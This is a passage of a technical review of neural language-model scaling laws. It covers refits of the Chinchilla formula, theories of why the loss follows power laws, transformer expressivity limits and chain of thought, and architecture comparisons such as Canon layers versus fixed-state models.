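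The three sets of constants predict similar losses but lead to very different recommendations. The last two columns of the table below apply each set to Gopher's compute, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 5.76 × 10²³ operations.

| Constants | Loss for Chinchilla | Loss for Gopher | Best size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.94 | 1.99 | 32 billion | 93 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.92 | 1.97 | 40 billion | 59 |
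| 2024 refit | 1.97 | 2.00 | 72 billion | 18 |

The refit agrees with the original team's other two methods and with the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen Chinchilla's size from the upper end of their three estimates, so the faulty fit did not harm the model. On a graph of the errors, the unrounded 2022 constants look almost as good as the refit, so the mistake is hard to spot by eye. Many combinations of N and D give nearly the same loss, so a small error in the loss can lead to a large error in the recommended size.

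### What the formula holds fixed

The formula's constants apply only to the family of architectures, mix of data and standard of tuning they were fitted on. The best split of compute between model size and data sometimes carries over to new data better than the constants do. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code. But when *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the loss formula to C4, assuming equal exponents for size and data, the floor was 1.87 and both exponents were 0.353. Changing the type of model can also change the split. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examines models that refine a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. Their exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models, but for the same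 compute they needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

If small models are worse tuned than large ones, the fitted curve is too steep and the loss it predicts for larger models is too low. Rules for transferring the learning rate between model sizes reduce this problem.

Even within one family, the formula becomes unreliable outside the conditions of the original runs. It has no term for repeated data, so it predicts the same loss for 100 passes through 10 billion tokens as for one pass through a trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it only to runs that made less than one pass through the data. It also has no term for numerical precision, so it predicts the same loss whether each parameter is stored in 4 bits or 16. Researchers have proposed terms for both, but each adds more constants to fit.

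Very long training is common because developers also pay to run a model after training it. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. With Gopher's training compute, the 2024 constants give a loss of 1.97 for the best model, which has 72 billion parameters, and 2.01 for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 9.6 trillion tokens. The smaller model would cost about a seventh as much to run per token. Many developers would accept that trade, but the prediction relies on the formula holding at 960 tokens per parameter. The formula already fails at the other extreme, where it badly fitted the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

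The curve may also bend at larger scales. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best results, and the lines differed. They took this as a sign that the best models for very large budgets may be even smaller than their rule predicts.

### How reliable current fits are

Fitting still causes expensive errors. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the popular method of fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. A parabola is symmetrical, but the curve of loss against model size is symmetrical only if α and β are equal. When they differ, the parabola's lowest point misses the true best size by the same proportion at every budget, so the recommended size is wrong even though the exponent is right. The error was about 4% with perfect artificial data from the Chinchilla formula and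 models ranging from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size.

The parabola method's error can be much larger on real data. Czech and colleagues recovered Meta's published small-scale results for Llama 3 and extrapolated them to the compute used for its largest version. The parabola method gave a token count about 60% higher than fitting the full formula did. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Most of the error came from compute budgets where the tested model sizes were not centred on the best one or where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum. When the researchers removed those runs, the two methods nearly agreed.

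They recommend fitting all five constants with a simpler search. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so a computer can solve for those three directly and search only over the two exponents.

Even with a better search, very different formulas can match the same small models. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of runs, then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. They extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard search had missed the best fit, but on artificial data, even two fits whose errors were within 1% of the minimum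 differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose reporting the full range of forecasts from nearly optimal fits.

The formula itself is also in dispute. In the Chinchilla formula, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the size and data terms to an adjustable power, so the effect of extra data depends on the model's size, as it does in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. The revised formula extrapolated better to held-out runs with more compute. At the compute used for the largest current models, the fitted formulas' estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter differ by a factor of 100.

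Adding constants to a formula can make its predictions less accurate, even when it improves the fit. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas with two, three and five constants to the smaller members of Pythia, a family of public research models. The error on these models fell from 4.7% to 2.7% and then 2.1%. On the larger models, which the fit had not used, the error fell with three constants but rose with five. Zhao recommends checking whether a fit's remaining errors follow a pattern, since a pattern suggests that the formula is missing something.

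### How the formula does on the four tests

The formula closely matches the losses of the models used to fit it, though other curves fit better. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), statistical methods with no fixed formula had almost half the formula's average squared error on validation data. Both approaches led to similar splits of compute between model size and data, so the formula can be useful even if it isn't exactly right.

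The formula's record on extrapolation is mixed. Chinchilla used nearly 200 times the compute of the largest fixed budget in the 2022 study, and it beat Gopher as predicted, but a correct ranking is weak evidence for a precise loss such as 1.94. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs with less compute and used it to predict their runs with more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss well from its own carefully matched small runs, but this does not guarantee that other laboratories can extrapolate as far.

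Hoffmann and colleagues derived the three terms by separating the sources of error, but the exponents they measured were lower than theory suggested. They had theoretical reasons to expect about 0.5 for both size and data. Results for two-layer networks suggested this value for size, and results on gradient-based training suggested it as the best possible value for data. The measured exponents were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the parameters would divide the size term by 3.2, but with 0.34 they divide it by only 2.2. The theory available in 2022 therefore explained why there should be three terms but did not provide the exponents needed for a forecast.

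The formula works better when someone deliberately changes the size and the amount of data. For a training run of 10²¹ operations, Kaplan and colleagues' law gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues' first method gave 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The formula cannot predict the effect of changing the architecture or data mix, because it has no term for either. A developer who changes one of them has to train another grid of small models and refit the constants.

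## Explaining why the loss follows a power law

Developers would need less refitting if they could calculate the exponents from the text and the architecture. Theorists have proposed several explanations of the power law, and most derive the exponent from some property of the data or the network.

### The dimension of the data

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes a geometric explanation to Sharma and Kaplan, who related the power law's exponent to the dimension of the data manifold. Each input to a network may consist of thousands of numbers, but real data might vary in only d independent ways and so lie on a d-dimensional surface, the manifold.

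Suppose a network with N parameters divides this surface into about N cells and uses a simple approximation in each. The width of a cell then shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the approximation in each cell is flat, the error comes from the curvature it misses, which grows as the square of the width. The loss above the floor grows roughly as the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d), giving a size exponent of 4/d. Using 16 times the parameters would divide this loss by 256 on a two-dimensional surface, but by only 2.5 on a 12-dimensional one. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data, since extra examples also fill the surface more densely.

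Testing the formula requires measuring d independently of the exponent. The fitted exponents don't give a single value of d to compare that measurement with. The 2022 exponent of 0.34 requires about 12 dimensions, while Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 requires about 53.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues start from what a model has to learn. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it, and models learn the most frequently useful skills first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th skill on the list helps with a fraction

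p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

of all tokens. Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k, which makes the fractions add up to one.

Suppose that each token depends on a single skill, and that the average loss is b on tokens whose skill the model lacks and a on all the others. A model with the first n skills then has the loss

L = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

Replacing the sum with an integral from n to infinity gives

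L ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] n^−α.

The loss above the floor, a, therefore falls as n^−α. To get a scaling law, we need to know how n depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, c, then a network with N parameters has room for n = N/c skills, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. Suppose instead that data is the limit, and that a model needs to see r examples of a skill to learn it. Skill k comes up about D × p_k times in D tokens, so the rarest skill the model can learn is the one for which D × p_n = r. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent for a single pass through the data by assuming that a skill half as common takes twice as many training steps to learn.

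The exponent for data is smaller than the one for parameters because the skills a model learns later appear less often in the training data. If α is 0.34, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters but about 22 times the data.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. They chose the subtasks' frequencies so that α was 0.4, for which the theory predicts exponents of 0.4 for size and 0.29 for data. Small networks roughly followed both predictions, with more scatter for size, and learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each subtask abruptly, but the loss averaged over all subtasks fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a power law when the data has the right structure,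 which the researchers had built into this task.

Language is a harder test because nobody has a list of its skills. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of six Pythia models fell with size with an exponent of 0.083, after excluding a seventh model that broke the trend. If the theory is right, the frequency of the kth most common skill should fall as k^−1.083. To estimate these frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that such tokens rely on the same part of the model. From largest to smallest, the group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more.

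Michaud and colleagues describe the two values as roughly compatible, but the test is weak. Subtracting one from each gives α, the quantity the theory depends on, and 0.24 is almost three times 0.083. Ten times the parameters would divide the loss by 1.7 if α were 0.24, but by 1.2 if it were 0.083. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes, so each token would have to depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

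The theory also links the size and data exponents, so researchers can test it without a list of skills. A size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. The table applies the same rule to three published fits.

| Fit | Size exponent | Data exponent the theory predicts | Fitted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
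| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

The theory agrees fairly well with the 2022 fit but fails against the replication. It predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the size exponent α, but in two of the three fits the data exponent is larger. The replication deserves more weight than the 2022 fit because it corrected that fit's errors, so the evidence is against this simple version of the theory.

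Even the corrected exponents depend on the additive 2022 formula, which, according to *Skaling*, systematically misjudges the loss when data is scarce and when models train for unusually long. In the discrete-skills theory, a model stops learning new skills when it runs out of either room for more skills or data, so the loss should follow the larger of two terms instead of their sum. A fairer test of the theory would fit that version to the same runs.

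### Solvable models

Other theorists simplify the network until they can calculate its loss. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) uses a standard example from Maloney, Roberts and Sully. The inputs vary in many independent directions, and the variance in the i-th direction is i^−(1+s), so a larger s concentrates the variance in fewer directions. The network computes N fixed, random features of each input, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them, so learning reduces to linear regression. The loss falls as a power of N, with an exponent that depends on s and on how the function to be learned is constructed.

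*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a version closer to language. A bigram model predicts each token from the previous one alone. This one represents tokens by fixed random vectors, whose length limits how much the model can store. Token frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the k-th most common token is proportional to a negative power of k. Enoch and Dohmatob use that power, the vocabulary size and the vector length to calculate how far the loss will be above the best possible value. Their curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. However, a bigram model ignores everything before the previous token, and transformers predict well in large part because they use that earlier text.

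These models derive the power law in the loss from a power law in the data, as the discrete-skills theory does. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of connected points, where the next step depends only on the current point. The loss followed scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. The power law in a language model's loss is therefore weak evidence that a power law in its training text explains it.

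### Too many features for the available dimensions

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that the power law comes from interference between features inside the network. A model of width m represents each token as a vector of m numbers but encodes many more than m features. The features' directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition, and this overlap causes the interference.

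Liu and colleagues studied weak and strong superposition in a toy model. When superposition is weak, the network represents only the most frequent features and keeps them separate. The exponent then depends on how often each feature occurs, much as in the discrete-skills theory. When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature, and the loss is proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m. The researchers also report that four families of open language models have strong superposition and match the toy model's predictions quantitatively.

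The position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) extends this into a theory of all the main exponents. Liu and Gore argue that a model's layers make similar corrections whose errors partly average out, which adds a loss proportional to one over the number of layers. A transformer with width m and ℓ layers has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so doubling both width and depth multiplies the number of parameters by eight. It also halves the loss from limited width and the loss from limited depth, so the size exponent is 1/3.

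The theory also gives an exponent of 1/3 for data, which comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's final scores into probabilities. As the predictions become more sharply peaked, the gradients shrink, and the gap between the loss and its final value falls as training time to the power −1/3. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens in a single pass through the data, so the same exponent applies to data. Under this theory, changing the text or the architecture changes the constants in the scaling law but not the exponents.

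The published fits are compatible with this. The size exponents of 0.34 and 0.348 are close to 1/3, and the data exponents of 0.28 and 0.366 lie on either side of it. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary, four Pythia models gave values from 0.31 to 0.37. But in most of their fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values, adjusted only the constants and left out the least-trained models. A good match in these fits shows that 1/3 is possible but doesn't rule out nearby values. The theory still makes a strong prediction, since a single family of large, well-trained transformers whose exponents changed with the text would refute it.

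### An exponent from the statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They calculate the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text and expect it to differ between texts.

The first property is the conditional entropy H_n, which measures how uncertain the next token is given the previous n tokens. H_n falls as n grows, because more context makes the next token easier to predict. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap between H_n and its limiting value shrinks as n^−γ.

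The second is how strongly tokens n places apart are related. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the researchers compare how often the two occur n places apart with how often they would by chance. The differences form a table whose largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern. That strength falls roughly as n^−κ (the paper writes β for κ).

The exponent then follows in three steps:

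1. In a text of D tokens, some pairs look related by accident, and this noise shrinks as 1/√D. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the real correlation, n^−κ, stands out from the noise.
2. The greatest usable distance, n*, is where the two are about equal. Setting n*^−κ equal to D^(−1/2) makes n* grow as D^(1/(2κ)).
3. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at n*. The loss above the floor therefore falls as n*^−γ, which is D^(−γ/(2κ)).

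Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns of the table follow from the values they measured.

| Text | γ | κ | Predicted data exponent | Growth in usable context with ten times the data | Loss above the floor with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
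| TinyStories | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 3.7 times | 0.64 of its former value |
| WikiText | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 3.4 times | 0.72 of its former value |

To check the predictions, they trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. They used the GPT-2 design on both texts, with two ways of encoding a token's position, and also used a Llama-style design on TinyStories. The standard model had about 98 million parameters, and the largest one for WikiText had 600 million. To make sure that data was the limiting factor, they checked whether larger models did better. They also tuned the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of passes for each amount of data.

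On both texts, the measured loss fell along a line with about the predicted slope, especially when the models could read long contexts. Cagnetta and colleagues compare the slopes on a graph and do not report a separately fitted exponent with an error range, so it is hard to say whether the prediction was within 0.01 of the true exponent or only within 0.03.

In a second, more demanding check, the researchers plotted a separate learning curve for predictions made from each context length n. According to the theory, these curves should merge into one if each loss is multiplied by n^γ and each amount of data is divided by n^(2κ). The original curves were well separated, and after rescaling they nearly coincided. This would be unlikely to happen by accident, because the same two exponents, γ and κ, have to align all the curves.

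The derivation assumes that models quickly learn to use the context within reach. If they learn this more slowly than the reach grows, the speed of that learning sets the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens in a model trained on TinyStories. In every case, the remaining error fell faster than D^−0.19, as the theory requires. The researchers expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks.

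This is the strongest result so far on the derivation test, but it isn't quite an a priori prediction, because someone had to train a good model on the text before the theory could predict how models would learn from it. Counting occurrences is enough to measure κ but not γ, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. The researchers instead estimated γ from the losses of the models they had trained on the most data. Their estimates were consistent across architectures, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

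In WikiText, the correlations fall at one rate over short distances and at another over longer ones, and Cagnetta and colleagues chose to use the short-distance rate. With their largest datasets, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens. Developers now train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, where the long-distance rate might matter. The theory also doesn't predict the size exponent, the floor or the constant in front of the power law, so it cannot predict a loss such as 1.94 nats.

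Liu and Gore suggest that each theory could be right at a different stage of training. Early on, the model's predictions are fairly flat and the exponent depends on the data. Later the predictions sharpen, and softmax sets the exponent at 1/3. The difference is large, since ten times the data would divide the data term by 1.4 with an exponent of 0.14 and by 2.2 with 1/3. The fitted values of 0.28 and 0.366 are closer to 1/3 than to 0.14, but they come from a collection of text for which Cagnetta and colleagues did not measure γ and κ.

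Training on repeated data could help distinguish between the two theories. Liu and Gore argue that once a dataset is large and varied enough, the number of training steps limits the loss, so further passes over the same text may keep lowering it. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that the limit is noise in the text, which another pass over the same tokens doesn't remove. They trained their models for at least eight passes, and the loss still depended on the amount of text. But their datasets were small, so Liu and Gore could reply that the data was not yet varied enough.

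### Effects of the optimizer and the architecture

Ramani and Jain found that the choice of optimizer changes the size exponent in the random-feature model. Liu and Gore expect it to change only the constants, and Cagnetta and colleagues' formula has no term for it. With s = 1, which Ramani and Jain consider typical of language, plain gradient descent gave an exponent of 0.12. A stand-in for AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, gave 0.16, and a stand-in for the newer optimizer Muon gave 0.31. Gradient descent learns the strong directions in the data first, as in Saxe and colleagues' linear network, while the Muon stand-in learns the directions at more equal speeds. When the directions were more equal in strength, with s = 0.25, the three exponents were much closer, at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35.

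These simulations use a network that cannot learn new features. Each of these optimizers ran for only 2,000 steps, so some of the difference may reflect unfinished training. Results from real language models are also evidence against a large effect. If Muon improved the exponent, its advantage over AdamW would grow with model size. Ramani and Jain cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which its speedup shrank from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

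There is less evidence on architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that convolutional networks, best known from image recognition, can learn some artificial languages with a hierarchical structure from less data than transformers need. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reproduces several main results about language with two-layer transformers, so a power law probably doesn't require many layers. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the exponent can depend on whether a network learns new features and on how researchers preprocess the data.

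### What would count as success

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues concluded that no framework could robustly predict the exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings. They counted Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation as progress. Their conclusion still seems right, because that derivation covers only one of the two exponents and has passed tests on only two small datasets.

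To overturn it, a team would have to publish predictions of both exponents for several large, varied texts and more than one architecture, then train the models and find that the predictions hold. The team would need to measure the texts' properties without using the models under test. It should also choose texts on which the theories disagree. For example, if γ/(2κ) came to 0.15 for one text and 0.30 for another, Liu and Gore's theory would still predict 1/3 for both once the models were well trained. The fits would also have to be much more precise than existing ones. Correcting the 2022 fit moved the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.366, a shift about as large as the gap between the discrete-skills prediction of 0.25 and Liu and Gore's 1/3.

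## Working out what the architecture changes

Most theories of the exponent assume a transformer, but developers keep changing its design. They vary its depth and width, replace attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, or split the feed-forward networks into many parts. The architecture limits what a model can compute, affects how much it learns from a given amount of data, and determines which training settings suit it. Theorists have proved much about the limits and can partly predict the settings. Researchers still mostly have to train a new architecture to find out what it will learn.

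### Limits on a fixed number of layers

A transformer makes one pass through its layers for each token it produces, so it can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence per token, however long the input. Computer scientists make this precise by comparing the model to a circuit, a set of simple gates wired together without loops. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length n, using gates that compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

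Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the main results. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in around log n bits, where n is the number of positions in the input, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof builds a small circuit for each part of each layer and joins the circuits together. The circuit needs majority gates because attention averages over all n positions. If the number of bits is fixed, the transformer can solve only the smaller set of problems that need no majority gates.

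Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list problems that probably lie outside TC⁰, including simulating every finite-state machine, solving systems of linear equations, and deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰, so *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes the TC⁰ result as evidence rather than proof that a transformer cannot solve the path problem in one pass.

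These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. In the block-combining method that some of Li, Guo and Andreas's models used to track rearranged objects, for example, ten layers can handle 1,024 rearrangements if the blocks double in length at each layer, and eleven can handle 2,048. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve the path problem if their depth grows only as log n. With a fixed depth, the width would probably have to grow faster than any power of n to get beyond TC⁰. In theory, then, adding layers helps more with long chains of dependent steps than making layers wider.

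### How written steps extend the limit

A model can also work through a problem in writing before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. Each written token becomes input to the next pass, so the model gets more sequential steps without more layers. The gain depends on how many tokens it writes:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
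| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the last two rows and a looser version of the second row, which *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* tightened. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that even a small increase in the number of steps strictly increases what a transformer can compute.

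Merrill and Sabharwal prove that written steps add power by having a transformer simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the past movements to get the machine's current position, then looks up the symbol the machine wrote the last time it was there.

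The construction assumes that precision grows as log n, that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, and that a token cannot attend to itself. It also needs a slightly more general version of the normalisation that transformers apply to their vectors. Real models use softmax attention, which gives some weight to every position. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax transformers can also simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write. Anyone forecasting a model's abilities from its architecture therefore has to specify how much the model can write before it answers.

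### Copying with a fixed-size memory

A transformer's attention can use every earlier token, so its working memory grows with the input. State-space models such as Mamba, and the related linear-attention models, save memory by compressing all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that the fixed size limits how much these models can copy.

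Suppose the input is L tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of size D, which gives D^L possible inputs. If the state can take only S different values, the model can copy at most S of those inputs correctly, so it fails with probability at least 1 − S/D^L. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the model cannot copy reliably beyond about 2,050 tokens. The proof holds for any parameters and any rule for updating the state. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so the same state could hold a longer passage of it.

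A transformer with only two layers can copy far longer strings. It takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the input, and writes whichever token came next. This fails only if the input contains the same run of n tokens twice. With 300 random letters and n = 5, the chance of a repeat is below 300²/26⁵, or 0.8%. The construction relies on a special position encoding that limits some attention heads to the last few tokens.

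Both proofs concern what some setting of the parameters could do, but training might never find that setting. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. The transformers made errors when the input contained long repeated runs, which suggests that they had learned something like the lookup method in the proof. The theorem cannot explain why Mamba learned slowly, because 300 random letters carry only about 1,400 bits, far less than its state can hold.

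### Comparing architectures on artificial tasks

Proofs don't settle what models learn, so researchers have to train different architectures on the same data and compare them. On a typical academic budget, these comparisons often show very little. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that changing the random seed could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to hide most differences between architectures.

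He instead trained much smaller models from scratch on five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. For most tasks he used three levels of difficulty and four model sizes, with 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 768. All architectures saw the same data in the same order for the same number of steps, and he reported the best result from several learning rates. The comparison therefore measures how quickly each architecture learns a skill rather than whether it could ever learn it.

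The table compares transformers with three fixed-state designs. Gated linear attention (GLA) gradually weakens old information as it stores new information, Gated DeltaNet also corrects what it has stored, and Mamba2 is a state-space model.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links through a shuffled list | Transformers follow chains 2 to 4 times as long |
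| Brevo | List everything an item depends on, directly or indirectly | Mamba2 is weakest; the others are close |
| Capo | Memorise invented biographies after 100 exposures to each | Fixed-state models store about 40% more per parameter |
| Mano | Do multi-step arithmetic modulo 23 without writing any steps | GLA is weakest; the others are close |
| Lano | Write sentences that obey an invented grammar | The best transformer variant leads |

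For these comparisons, Allen-Zhu gave every model "Canon layers", which compute a weighted sum of the vectors of each token and the three before it, and add the result to that token's vector. Without these layers, a transformer has to use attention even to pass information to the next token. On one version of Depo, an ordinary transformer's accuracy was close to zero on chains of four links, whereas a transformer with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-link chains right. Canon layers increase the number of parameters by less than 0.5%.

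Canon layers also changed the ranking of the fixed-state models. Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet beat the original GLA, but both had a built-in component that GLA lacked, which mixes neighbouring tokens. Once every model had Canon layers, most of their advantage disappeared. In earlier comparisons, researchers had probably attributed gains from simple local mixing to the two models' more elaborate memory rules.

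Allen-Zhu also tested mixture-of-experts models, which have many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. After 100 exposures to each biography, a model with 32 experts had learned only about a tenth as much as an ordinary transformer. Adding Canon layers recovered at least half of the shortfall. The result applies to rare facts, since differences between architectures in this task mostly fade by 1,000 exposures.

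### Testing the findings on real text

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) then trained 64 models of 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of real text. Transformers with Canon layers beat ordinary ones in all eight matched pairs, by 0.8 to 1.5 points on an average of 13 benchmarks when each model used its best learning rate. GLA again caught up with Gated DeltaNet when both had Canon layers. The artificial tasks had thus predicted which designs would do better, though not by how much. Allen-Zhu invented Canon layers and ran both sets of experiments, so an independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

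Models with nearly equal loss differed greatly in their ability to retrieve facts from their input. With 8 billion parameters and Canon layers, the transformer and Gated DeltaNet reached perplexities of 9.19 and 9.20 on Wikipedia text, and Gated DeltaNet scored slightly higher on the benchmark average. Allen-Zhu also gave all the models five people's birth years, scattered through unrelated text, and asked for one of them. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, both 8-billion-parameter transformers answered correctly more than 97% of the time, while no fixed-state model of that size exceeded 68.2%. With 4,000 tokens, the transformer with Canon layers scored 94.6% and the best fixed-state model scored 50.2%.

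Each layer of these fixed-state models has room for about a million numbers, far more than it needs to store five birth years. Someone who knew the copying theorem would have predicted this weakness, but only on much longer inputs.

Transformers also failed at a task well within their theoretical limits. Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years, then said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Even without any unrelated text, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%. Yet transformers with at most 12 layers had learned to follow chains of 16 links in the artificial task, where the training data was full of suitable examples. The larger models probably failed because of their training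 data, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining.

Hybrid models combine attention with fixed-state layers to get good recall with less computation. Allen-Zhu cites earlier work in which, at 8 billion parameters, a hybrid of attention and Mamba2 looked up phone book entries better than Mamba2 alone. His own exploratory hybrids mixed the two kinds of layer in several ways and proportions, but none could reliably answer the two-step birth-year question. He suggests that attention does the recall in hybrids while the other layers supply knowledge, though he did not test this directly.

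### A shifted curve or a steeper one

A developer planning a much larger model needs to know whether a better architecture shifts the scaling curve or makes it steeper. If a design always needs 30% fewer tokens to reach the same loss, the data term in the Chinchilla formula changes from B/D^β to 0.7^β × B/D^β. With the 2024 refit's β of 0.366, this term is 12% smaller at every scale, but the exponent stays the same. If the design increases the exponent instead, the percentage of tokens saved grows with scale.

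In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. The transformers' overall lead grew with model size, which is closer to a change of slope. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did but fell behind on later tokens.

Allen-Zhu estimated how much sooner a model with Canon layers reached the final score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, of the same model without them. All of these models trained on one trillion tokens.

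| Parameters | Tokens saved, transformer | Tokens saved, GLA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 62% |
| 3 billion | 32% | 40% |
| 8 billion | 28% | 24% |

The transformer's saving is roughly constant, as it would be if the curve had shifted. GLA's saving shrinks quickly as the models grow, so extrapolating from its smallest model would greatly exaggerate the benefit. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that three sizes are too few to establish a law, and MMLU scores jump by 2 or 3 points between checkpoints. When the 1.3-billion-parameter transformers were trained on two trillion tokens, the saving rose to 37%. That might indicate a steeper curve, but those runs also used different batch sizes and learning rates.

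### Reusing a small model's learning rate

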